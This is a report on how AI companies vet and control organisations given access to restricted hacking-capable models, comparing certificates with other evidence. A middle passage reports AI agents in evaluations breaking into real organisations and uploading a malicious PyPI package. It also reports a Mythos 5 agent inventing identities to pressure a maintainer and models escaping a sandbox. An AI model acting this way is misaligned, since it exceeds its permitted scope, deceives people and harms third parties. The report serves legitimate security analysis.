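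One victim was Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that on 1 April Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor did not answer questions about that claim, and mentions unconfirmed reports that the stolen data included details of customers' secret AI projects. A lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web (2026). Neither Smalley nor Nolan mentions any certificate at Mercor.

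On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would share only with the partners in Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documentation it had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

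*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. If this is right, malicious code in a free library helped strangers reach one of the world's most tightly restricted models in two weeks.

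### How much of the Mythos story did Anthropic confirm?

Anthropic said on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The link to Mercor, the contractor's role, the timing and the group's claim that it was only curious all rest on Bloomberg's reporting. VKTR noted that, by late April, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group still had access, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities.

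Anthropic's statements did not name the supplier either. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes the Financial Review as saying it was not clear which company was involved. Outsiders therefore can't look up the supplier's certificates.

Certificates might not have helped much. Anthropic had vetted the Glasswing partners, but the reported leak went through one of Anthropic's suppliers, so a rule that applicants must hold certificates wouldn't have applied. Anthropic could have asked the supplier for a SOC 2 report, and may have done so. But if Bloomberg is correct, the person involved was a current worker with some genuine access, so the auditors' check of user accounts could have found no problems.

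The number of people with access may matter more. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". For example, if a hypothetical 5,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on their access in a given year, the AI company should expect about five leaks a year. Halving the risk per person, an impressive result for any certificate, would still leave two or three. Limiting the model to 500 people instead would cut the expected number to one every two years. Anthropic's limits on users per organisation in its two higher tiers reduce this risk more directly than an auditor could.

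### A permission that still worked after 22 months

On 19 April, Vercel, which hosts websites and other software, disclosed a breach that had begun at Context AI, a company that sells software for analysing AI products. Vercel employees had connected Context AI's app to their work Google accounts through OAuth, which lets one service access another without a password. OAuth permissions keep working after a user changes their password, and companies rarely check which ones are still active.

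According to Trend Micro's early analysis, attackers compromised Context AI's app around June 2024, about 22 months before Vercel's announcement. They used the app to take over a Vercel employee's Google account and then enter Vercel's internal systems. There they could read some customers' settings, including any keys the customers had not marked as sensitive.

The breach could have led to diversion, because software companies often store the keys to their AI accounts in these settings. One Vercel customer wrote that OpenAI had warned them about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, and that the key had never existed outside Vercel. This is one person's report, and it doesn't establish that a stranger used the key. But if it is accurate, the customer lost control of its access to a model without making any mistake that an audit of its own staff would have caught.

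Trend Micro does not mention any certificate at Context AI or Vercel. It expects SOC 2 and ISO 27001 assessors to look at how long Vercel took to tell its customers, but they would do so only after the damage was done. An audit beforehand would normally include a list of the company's suppliers, but an app that one employee had connected might not have been on it. Trend Micro recommends that companies treat every such app as a supplier and review it regularly. An AI company could ask applicants whether they do this.

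An applicant's certificate is a weak guide to this kind of risk, since each of these incidents involved a company the victim relied on. Mercor used LiteLLM, Vercel's staff used Context AI, and Anthropic used a contractor. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 both cover supplier relationships, but an auditor would mostly check that a company has assessed its suppliers, which often means asking them for their own certificates.

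### Access for sale

Some people buy access from someone who already has it instead of breaking in. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The agency said attackers were combining hacking frameworks, which security professionals originally built to test their own defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

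A reseller might use stolen keys, accounts opened under false names, or a genuine customer's account. Good key management, which auditors check, would make the first harder. It wouldn't stop a customer from deliberately reselling its access, and that customer could still keep excellent records and pass its audit. Only the AI company is in a position to notice when one account's usage starts to look like that of many accounts.

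The agency found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave a typical attacker no new abilities. An ordinary model is enough for that, so the agency's remarks are not evidence that anyone is reselling the restricted models.

### Harm through accounts that looked legitimate

The best-known case of deliberate misuse involved Anthropic's general models. According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, a Chinese-backed group used Claude to run hacking operations in which AI agents did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per break-in. When Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025, it said the hackers had told Claude they were doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

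Vetted access should make this lie harder, because the AI company checks that the firm exists and that the person works there. A certificate could help a little, since a sham company would struggle to pass an honest audit. But the hackers could also have stolen a real firm's login, and its certificate would then have made them look more trustworthy.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes what may be the same campaign in its summary of Anthropic's first year of data on malicious users. It also notes that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models. More skilled attackers may choose open models because nobody is watching, so the published cases probably understate what the best attackers do.

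Neither summary describes an approved member of a vetted programme who set out to do harm, which is mildly reassuring. But the programmes are new, and a member's attack on a stranger's network could look very much like the testing it was approved to do. Even if AI companies had monitored all of Project Glasswing's roughly 200 partners perfectly and found no misuse, the true rate over that period could still be about 1.5%.

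Police equipment offers an older example of misuse by an approved customer. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells tools that unlock phones and copy their contents, mainly to police forces and other government agencies. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported in *A Digital Prison* that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used these tools on the phones of journalists and activists. Officers sometimes also installed spyware while they had the phone. Two months later, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped certain customers in Serbia from using its products.

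These customers used their own logins and had legal authority to search phones, which may be why misuse was easy to hide. A security certificate would cover how Cellebrite protects its own systems or how a police force protects its records, but not whose phones officers should open. Outside researchers found the evidence by examining the victims' phones, and Cellebrite could act only after they had published it.

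The comparison is weaker for a software firm testing its own code, which has less power and usually less motive to persecute anyone. It applies better to organisations that mainly serve law enforcement, and Anthropic is already more cautious with them.

### A government test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests powerful AI models, often before their release. Few organisations seeking access to these models could offer better credentials, and AI companies trust AISI enough to let it switch off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) does not name any security certificate that AISI holds, though it recommends that other organisations require Cyber Essentials throughout their supply chains.

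In late July 2026 AISI was running a routine test in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

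AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it. Anthropic later judged its model's behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

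AISI lists several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The test had no purpose-built live monitoring, so AISI discovered the activity three days after it began on 25 July. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved.

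The safeguards that ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 focus on worked at AISI that month, and a careful auditor could have been impressed. The sandbox, the sealed environment that separates the agents from AISI's other systems, held throughout, and no agent tried to break out of it. General security monitoring raised the alarm, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But these safeguards protect an organisation's own information, and the people at risk were strangers on the internet.

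ISO/IEC 27001's rule on reassessing risks after a significant change would have offered the best chance of a warning. AISI was running a different model on the same network. A good auditor might have counted that as a significant change and asked when AISI last reviewed its decision on internet access, but the standard does not guarantee that an auditor would ask this.

### An accidental connection, and a deliberate escape

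Irregular, a start-up that tests models for several leading AI companies, meant to keep its test environments off the internet but left them connected. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while trying to solve exercises that Irregular had built.

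In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third.

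In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in runs that its earlier search had missed. It dated from January, so the faulty setup had been in use, at least at times, for about six months without either company noticing. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's systems. Meta's models were involved too, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that cutting off internet access was a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular said it had "unintentionally" provided the access, according to CyberScoop.

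In this case, a competent check could have found the fault in minutes by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine. Whether an audit would have included that check depends mostly on its scope. Companies tend to submit systems that hold valuable information for audit, and a test environment full of invented companies holds none. Anthropic acknowledges that such environments can look low-risk for this reason. Neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's mentions Irregular holding a certificate, and both companies worked with it because of its skill in testing models.

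The danger also depended on the model. Anthropic (2026) recreated parts of these incidents in simulations. In an exercise that could not be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real behaviour. Even so, a deployer with the same certificate could be much more or less likely to cause harm depending on which model it was given, and an audit of the deployer can't capture that difference.

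Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Since August it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices, such as checking that the environment is sealed before each evaluation. Holding a security certificate is not among the practices listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

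On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI is not a deployer that someone else approved, but it states on its trust portal that a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate cover its products. The test was an internal one of the models' hacking skills, not a product, so it was probably outside the scope of both. Auditors would have been unlikely to find the flaw anyway, since nobody knew about it.

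### What the cases add up to

| Incident | Outcome | Certificate | Would it have given warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Breach that spread stolen credentials | SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, through Delve | No |
| Mercor, confirmed April 2026 | Breach | Not reported | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Diversion through a supplier | Supplier not named | Probably not, if a worker with genuine access was involved |
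| Context AI and Vercel, disclosed April 2026 | Breach, with possible diversion of customers' AI keys | Not reported | Only if auditors checked apps that employees had connected |
| Chinese-backed hackers, disclosed November 2025 | Misuse | None reported | Unlikely to apply |
| Serbian authorities and Cellebrite, reported December 2024 | Misuse of a phone-unlocking tool | Not reported | No |
| AISI, July 2026 | Unsafe operation | None named | Probably not |
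| Irregular, January to July 2026 | Unsafe operation | Not reported | Only if auditors tested that environment's connections |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unsafe operation | SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, for its products | No |

Only three of the nine cases involved an organisation that had approved access to a restricted or less-filtered AI model and played a part in what went wrong. These organisations were Anthropic's unnamed supplier, AISI and Irregular. Nobody has published whether any of them held a certificate.

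Nine cases would be far too few even if all the certificates were known. In the two invented examples earlier, organisations heading for trouble held certificates 60% of the time (a useful certificate) or 80% of the time (a worthless one). If researchers found ten organisations that had failed and seven were certified, that result would come up about 21% of the time with the useful certificate and 20% with the worthless one, so it would barely help tell them apart.

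The cases are also a skewed sample, because AISI and Anthropic searched their own records for failures and published them, which a careless organisation might not do. Certificates make the news mainly when they embarrass the organisations that hold them, as LiteLLM's badges did.

The LiteLLM attack could still produce better evidence than any of these cases. It hit more than 2,500 organisations within a few hours, and which ones it hit depended partly on who happened to install an update in that time. Certified and uncertified victims may therefore be more alike than they are in most comparisons of breaches. Researchers could count how many in each group lost keys that still worked a week later. AI companies already hold some of the data, because they can see which customers' keys strangers tried to use. They could ask those customers what certificates they held on 24 March.

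## What else could an AI company check before granting access?

Besides reading the documents an applicant submits, an AI company can scan the applicant's network from outside, ask about specific safeguards, find out who is behind the organization and look at its professional record. It can also send fake applications to its own reviewers to see whether they notice. The best of this evidence seems to predict breaches better than ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 certification has been shown to, but it is much less useful for predicting misuse.

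### Forecasting breaches from outside

Some signs of careless security are visible to anyone on the internet. A neglected mail server may forward spam for strangers, and an infected office computer may start scanning other networks for weaknesses. In 2015 Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tested whether such signs could forecast breaches without any help from the organisation concerned. They worked in four steps:

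1. They collected more than 1,000 reports of security incidents from three public databases, covering August 2013 to December 2014, and matched each victim to the internet addresses it controlled.
2. They measured how badly each organisation had set up its servers. For example, they looked for mail servers that forward messages for anyone, and for websites with encryption certificates that browsers don't trust (unrelated to the ISO kind). They also counted how many of its addresses appeared each day, over 60 days, on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning.
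3. From the daily counts they calculated how long an organisation's bad spells lasted and how often they returned. With a measure of size, this made 258 features per organisation.
4. They trained a *random forest*, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the earlier incidents and on random organisations with no reported incident. Then they tested it on later incidents.

The program flagged about 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and about 10% of those that didn't. It did about as well on incidents up to a year away as on those a month away.

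Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for access, 5% of them will have a breach within a year, and the program works as well on them as it did in the study:

| | Breach within a year | No breach | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 | 0.6% |
| All applicants | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

By Bayes' rule, the risk for a flagged organisation is (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%. For a cleared one it is 0.005 / 0.86 ≈ 0.6%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a clean result has one of 0.11, both close to the thresholds doctors use for strong evidence. The useful certificate in the invented example only separated organisations with a 9.5% risk from those with a 3.8% risk.

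Even so, two thirds of the flagged organisations would have no breach. If only 1% of all organisations had a breach, about 8% of those flagged would have one. An AI company would do better to examine flagged applicants closely than to refuse them all. In the example, its staff would examine 140 organisations instead of 1,000, and those 140 would include 45 of the 50 that would have a breach.

The speed of an organisation's response seems to have been especially informative. The length and frequency of its bad spells carried about twice as much weight in the forecast as the amount of bad traffic. They also show more directly than an auditor's check of records whether staff deal with problems promptly. Badly configured servers added a lot to the forecast but were poor predictors on their own.

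### Why the forecast would be weaker in practice

The study's figures probably overstate how well the method works. Liu and colleagues drew the organisations without incidents at random from about 2.9 million owners of internet addresses, most of them presumably small and obscure. The victims were organisations whose incidents had been recorded in a public database. The program, which used size as one of its features, may therefore have learned partly to tell large, prominent networks from small, obscure ones. That would help an AI company less, because it already knows whether an applicant is a bank, and its applicants resemble each other much more than the world's address owners do.

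The incidents also differ from the ones that worry AI companies. Liu and colleagues left out deliberate misuse by insiders, and just over half of the roughly 700 incidents from their largest database were attacks on web applications. They warn that they did not design the method to predict highly targeted, politically motivated attacks, and an organisation with access to a restricted hacking model might well attract those. Organisations seldom announce incidents unless they have to, so some of those counted as safe had probably been breached too.

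With an example threshold, the program flagged four of the five biggest breaches of 2014 and narrowly missed the fifth, Target. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the high score for the bank JP Morgan Chase belonged to Online Tech, a hosting company it used. When an organisation's website ran on another company's servers, Liu and colleagues often had to score the host's whole network. Many software firms now run almost everything on a large cloud provider, and a scan of the provider's addresses would show little about any one customer.

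An applicant can't easily fake this evidence, because someone else supplies it. The applicant could repair its encryption certificates the week before applying, but it couldn't change last year's blacklists.

Gandal and colleagues say that companies such as SecurityScorecard and BitSight sell security ratings that build on this kind of research, and they call the outside measurements crude but predictive. Two of the researchers behind the 2015 forecast worked at a third such company, QuadMetrics, so they had a commercial interest in the result. Later, Sarabi and colleagues (2016) added data on industries, and Nagle and colleagues (2017) found that networks with more open connection points had more traffic from hijacked computers. Neither result shows how well a commercial rating predicts breaches. An AI company could test this by buying a rating for every customer on the day it joins and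 comparing the ratings with later breaches.

### What insurers learn from claims

Insurers and brokers know which organisations made a claim and, often, what safeguards those organisations said they had. In *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' self-assessment answers with their claims. Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to make a breach-related claim. Rehearsing doesn't fix servers, so it may mainly be a sign of a well-run security team, but an AI company could still use it for prediction.

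The effect is small, though. If half of all applicants held rehearsals and the average risk were 5%, the risk would be about 4.7% with rehearsals and 5.3% without. A reviewer would learn far more from the outside scan, even if it worked only half as well as in 2015.

The same research shows that a safeguard can stop distinguishing safer organisations from riskier ones once nearly all of them have it. In 2023 Marsh's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* noted that many organisations had been slow to adopt some of 12 key controls, but by 2025 nearly all had multi-factor login. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the difference now lies in how thoroughly organisations apply their controls, for instance whether monitoring software runs on every computer or only on most. Phishing-resistant login still distinguished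 safer organisations. Once Anthropic requires it of all Defense Access customers on 15 December, it should protect their accounts, but it won't help Anthropic tell which customers are safer.

An AI company should therefore ask "on what share of your laptops?" and not "do you have it?". A yes-or-no question invites a yes.

In the *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) from At-Bay, an American insurer that also sells security services, 52% of all claims began with an email. The report covers more than 100,000 policy years. Attacks through remote access tools, which let staff connect from elsewhere, cost the most, at $433,000 on average. Attackers got in through remote access in 87% of ransomware claims in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. VPNs, which connect staff to a company's private network, accounted for 73% of cases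 where At-Bay knew the way in, up from 38% in 2023.

These percentages come only from organisations that made claims, so they lack a comparison group, as does a list of certified companies that suffered a breach. If 73% of the organisations without a claim also used a VPN, having one would not help predict a claim. *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (At-Bay, 2025) comes closer to a proper comparison because it ranks products by how often their users make claims. An AI company could use such a ranking without asking applicants anything, since outsiders can often identify a company's VPN equipment over the internet.

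At-Bay sells managed detection, in which an outside team watches a customer's systems around the clock, so it has a commercial interest in the 2025 ranking's conclusion that this is the most effective control against ransomware. At-Bay (2026) adds that none of its managed-detection customers filed a claim in 2025 for an attack by Akira, a ransomware gang, but this means little without the number of customers. The argument for round-the-clock monitoring is sensible, because two thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at weekends, when an office team would be at home. Insurers also lose money if they misjudge risk, which gives them a better reason than most sellers to assess security controls accurately.

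Ransomware gangs want money, and a claim for stolen funds is very different from an engineer lending out a login to an AI model. The findings about login and monitoring probably apply to diversion, but there is no reason to think they apply to misuse.

### Who is behind the company?

An AI company needs to verify an applicant's identity before it assesses the applicant's safeguards. Banks and other businesses have had to check their customers' identities for decades, and political scientists have tested how well one group of these businesses does it.

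Corporate service providers set up companies for customers, often within days. International rules require them to find out who really owns each company, because criminals can hide behind a *shell company*, which exists on paper but does no business. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as various kinds of customers, including would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers. They sent thousands of emails asking what a company would cost and what identity documents they would need. They assigned the customer profiles to providers at random, so any difference in the replies had to come from the profile or from chance.

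The first round, in 2010 and 2011, made 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 providers. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, give the results. Of the 2,781 replies:

- 27% refused the business;
- 51% asked for a copy of a photo identity document, though about half of these didn't require anyone to authenticate it;
- 22% offered to set up the company with no identification at all.

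In the United States, 42% of the providers that replied did not ask for identification. Providers in offshore centres, which have a worse reputation, were stricter than those in rich countries.

More worrying for an AI company, the providers refused an ordinary consultant and one with obvious warning signs at nearly the same rate. A check that turns away good and bad customers at the same rate, however much paperwork it involves, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so passing it is no evidence that a customer is safe.

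The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 and found no improvement, although many countries had tightened their laws in between. Providers offered an untraceable company in 10% of approaches, compared with 8.7% a decade earlier. The two rounds used different lists of providers, so the difference may not reflect a real change in their behavior. ICIJ, the network of journalists that published the Panama Papers, describes a related test in which banks also accepted risky customers in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

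Findley and colleagues also compared the providers' behaviour with the strictness of each country's laws on paper. Providers tended to behave better where laws were stricter, but strictness accounted for only 17% of the variation among jurisdictions. The researchers call that relatively strong, though it would be a disappointing result for a certificate.

A business registration number is therefore weak proof of who an applicant is. Registers that list owners may not help either, because companies can write whatever they like in some of them. The British register, for example, had an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Anthropic asks organisations for a legal name, an address and a registration number, but its published list of requirements does not include who owns them. Its checks on people are stronger than those most of the providers did. The person applying must have the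 physical identity document ready, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. A criminal could still recruit someone with a clean passport to front a shell company, but the police could then identify that accomplice.

### Fake companies that bought radioactive material

Findley and colleagues tested the checks by posing as customers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested the controls on radioactive material in the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most American states license companies to buy such material for uses like treating cancer or finding flaws in welds. A terrorist could put the material in a "dirty bomb", which spreads it with ordinary explosives.

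In 2007 GAO applied for licences for two invented businesses with post office boxes for addresses. One got a genuine licence, which investigators altered to order far more than it allowed. GAO withdrew the other application when the regulator said it would visit the premises.

The regulators then began visiting every unknown applicant, and GAO tried again. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes three fake companies that rented empty offices and left them unfurnished, so that a careful visitor would refuse a licence. Two regulators refused. One of them asked questions about the business that the investigators struggled to answer, and couldn't verify the work history GAO had made up for the company's safety officer. The third regulator accepted promises that the company would build facilities and hire staff later, and its official handed over the licence at the end of the visit. GAO altered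 a copy of the licence and got two sellers to agree to supply enough material between them to reach a more dangerous category.

The NRC also audits the regulators, typically every four years. The regulator that GAO fooled was rated satisfactory in every area at its latest review. One of the two that refused had recently been under special oversight, partly because of weaknesses in its licensing staff. With only three regulators, the pattern may be chance, but a good audit result didn't guarantee good judgement in GAO's test.

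For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged licences, sent copies to two American sellers, and paid for dangerous material. It was delivered to the pickup point, where they refused it and the carrier took it back. For material at that level, the rules let a seller rely on a copy of the licence without calling the regulator. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO made the forgeries from images it found on the internet.

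One forgery failed because a foreign seller checked the licence with the state regulator, although no American rule required this and the seller stood to lose a sale. The regulator called the FBI, which traced the order to GAO.

GAO recommended that the NRC require such calls immediately. The NRC agreed with the idea but not with the urgency, arguing that GAO had considered the possible harm from an attack but not its likelihood. It had begun work in December 2021 on a rule to require them and preferred to continue with that. According to the 2024 edition of GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, the Commission later voted not to proceed with the draft, and nearly all the work stopped.

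An AI company that accepts an uploaded copy of an ISO certificate, as Anthropic does when there is no public link, is in the same position as the sellers. Emailing the certification body or audit firm, at an address the reviewer finds separately, would expose a forgery for almost no money.

### Testing the reviewers

An AI company could copy GAO's method and have outsiders submit fake applications without telling its reviewers. Three applications would be too few to learn much, because if reviewers approved one, their true approval rate for such fakes could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 90%. If they rejected all 30 in a larger batch, the true rate would probably be below 10%.

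The company should also vary the applications at random, as Findley and colleagues did. Half of the fake applications might include a warning sign, such as a testing firm whose website is a month old or a client reference that nobody answers. If reviewers approve both halves equally often, they are checking that the documents exist without reading them. Including some genuine small firms that agree to take part would also help, because reviewers could pass the first test by refusing every unfamiliar applicant.

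A private company can't do everything GAO did, because forging a passport or a government licence is a crime. It could instead use real people who agree to take part, and ask an audit firm to write a false report for the test. The test would end when the reviewer decides, so no fake applicant would need access to the model. Anthropic's published rules don't mention such tests, though the company would have good reason to keep them secret.

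Fake applications test how well reviewers screen applicants, but not how customers behave once approved. If an employee of an approved firm turns malicious a year later, the firm would still have passed the most careful review.

### Does skill show good intent?

Security firms applying to Anthropic can qualify with evidence such as a recent credit in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), full membership of FIRST (the forum of incident-response teams), or a testing accreditation. In-house teams can offer staff qualifications such as OSCP, which tests the ability to break into computers.

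Staff certifications such as the OSCP are good evidence that a firm can do the work it describes. They are much weaker evidence of its intent, because a criminal gang also needs people who can find flaws. If skilled criminals pass the OSCP exam as easily as skilled defenders, the certificate has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for misuse. A skilled person who intends harm could also do more of it with a powerful model than a beginner could.

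The best argument for accepting a CVE credit is that it is evidence of good behaviour as well as skill. Someone found a flaw they might have sold or used, and it ended up in a public catalogue where the software's maker could fix it. But a patient criminal could report one minor flaw in an obscure program and keep the valuable ones, and Anthropic publishes no minimum severity. Ten years of such reports would be far harder to produce as a cover than a single recent one, and a reviewer could count them in minutes.

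Accreditation and FIRST membership give a firm something to lose. FIRST asks existing members to sponsor new teams, which means vouching for them. A penetration-testing firm that attacked a stranger's network could lose its accreditation and most of its customers. That risk should discourage the owners of an established firm, who would bear the loss. It is weaker protection against a single employee, and Red Team Access can cover up to 75 users, perhaps few of whom earned the credits in the firm's name.

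Anthropic asks smaller firms that lack proofs such as a CVE credit for a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months, which is more relevant evidence. A client can confirm that a firm stayed within the agreed targets, which is the conduct Anthropic wants to predict. But a firm with one CVE credit doesn't have to provide a reference. Anthropic could ask both kinds of firm for a client reference and phone the client.

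None of this addresses unsafe operation. AISI and Irregular had as much skill with powerful models as almost anyone, and their tests still reached real systems.

### How the evidence compares

The table gives judgements, because nobody has measured most of these against what AI customers later did.

| Evidence | What it predicts | How hard it is to fake | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 | Breaches, to an unknown degree; little about misuse | Easy to forge if nobody calls the issuer; a lenient auditor is a subtler route | High for an applicant that doesn't already have one; very low for the AI company |
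| Outside measurement | Breaches, strongly in 2013–14 data and probably less so among similar applicants | Hard, especially for past traffic | Low for the AI company, nothing for the applicant |
| Answers about particular controls | Breaches and probably diversion, weakly for each control | Easy, unless the AI company can confirm them | Low for both |
| Identity and ownership | Whether the applicant is a front; otherwise untested | Easy with a shell company, harder with a live check of a real person | Low to moderate |
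| Professional record | Competence; perhaps a little about intent | One credit is cheap for a skilled person; a long record and real clients are not | Low |

Outside measurement of a firm's security is free for the firm, which helps the small businesses that certification tends to shut out. But it may reveal very little about a business with eight employees, which might own no servers at all. For these applicants, an AI company would have to rely on checking who the people are and calling the clients they have worked for.

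## What can an AI company require and observe after granting access?

Checks on an applicant's certificate, network and clients end on the day the AI company approves the applicant. The company can then start refusing service to a customer whose settings are wrong and monitoring what the customer does with the model.

An AI company can accept a customer's promise about a safeguard or enforce the same safeguard as a condition of access. Larkfield, the imaginary payroll company, could sign a statement that its engineers use no permanent API keys, but the statement could be false or a year out of date. After approval, an administrator still has to assign the hacking abilities to a particular workspace in Claude Console, the website where organisations manage their use of Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic, the workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If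 Larkfield's permanent keys are still switched on, its engineers don't get the model, even if the company has signed the statement.

Verizon found that most companies fell out of compliance with PCI DSS between yearly assessments. Enforced conditions also avoid this problem because the platform checks them continuously.

### Conditions the platform enforces

Until 15 December 2026, a Defense Access workspace can use only API keys that expire within seven days. After that, it can't use keys at all. Red Team and Specialized workspaces in the Console already have to turn keys off, which is stricter than the application, where those customers attest only that they replace keys every seven days. With keys turned off, the shared file would contain no key for a former Larkfield engineer to copy.

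If a key expires after seven days, a thief who copies it at a random point in that period and leaves can use it for three and a half days on average. Expiry does little against an intruder who is still inside the deployer's systems, because the intruder can copy the next key too.

Abolishing keys requires some other way for software to identify itself. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes its replacement, which works like this:

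1. An administrator links an identity that a program already has, such as its account with a cloud provider, to a "service account" at Anthropic.
2. When the program needs the model, it presents a signed token from the cloud provider.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the administrator's rules and issues a temporary pass, limited to what that service account may do.
4. Anthropic records every request under the service account's name.

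Nobody has to store a permanent secret, and the log records which program made each request, whereas with a shared key it would record only that somebody had the key. An attacker who controls the program's cloud account can still obtain passes, so the protection depends on that account's security.

**Phishing-resistant login.** A hardware passkey resists fake websites because it checks that the site is genuine before it responds. Individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme who don't use one get only ordinary access. An article carried by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, argues that this rule makes hijacked accounts harder to resell. That is plausible for stolen accounts but less convincing for willing sellers, since an employee can tap the key and then let somebody else use the session.

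**Seat limits and separate workspaces.** Every administrator of the organisation counts towards Anthropic's caps on users in the two higher tiers. If Larkfield went over its limit, all its workspaces would lose the special access until it was back under, so the whole team has a reason to guard against careless additions. Larkfield may add only people on the team named in its application and can't assign the access to the default workspace. However, the Console counts three colleagues who share a login as one user. A hardware key makes sharing more awkward, so the login rule and the seat limit work better together than alone.

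Enforcement is looser on some other products. Anthropic's Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access, which turns on automatically for every user.

| Safeguard | Who ensures it | What it mainly prevents | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No API keys, or short-lived ones | Platform | Diversion | An intruder still inside the deployer's systems |
| Phishing-resistant login | Platform, or the deployer's own login system | Diversion | An employee who logs in for someone else |
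| Seat limits, separate workspaces | Platform | Diversion | Shared sessions |
| Devices the organisation controls | Deployer's word | Diversion | A personal laptop nobody mentions |
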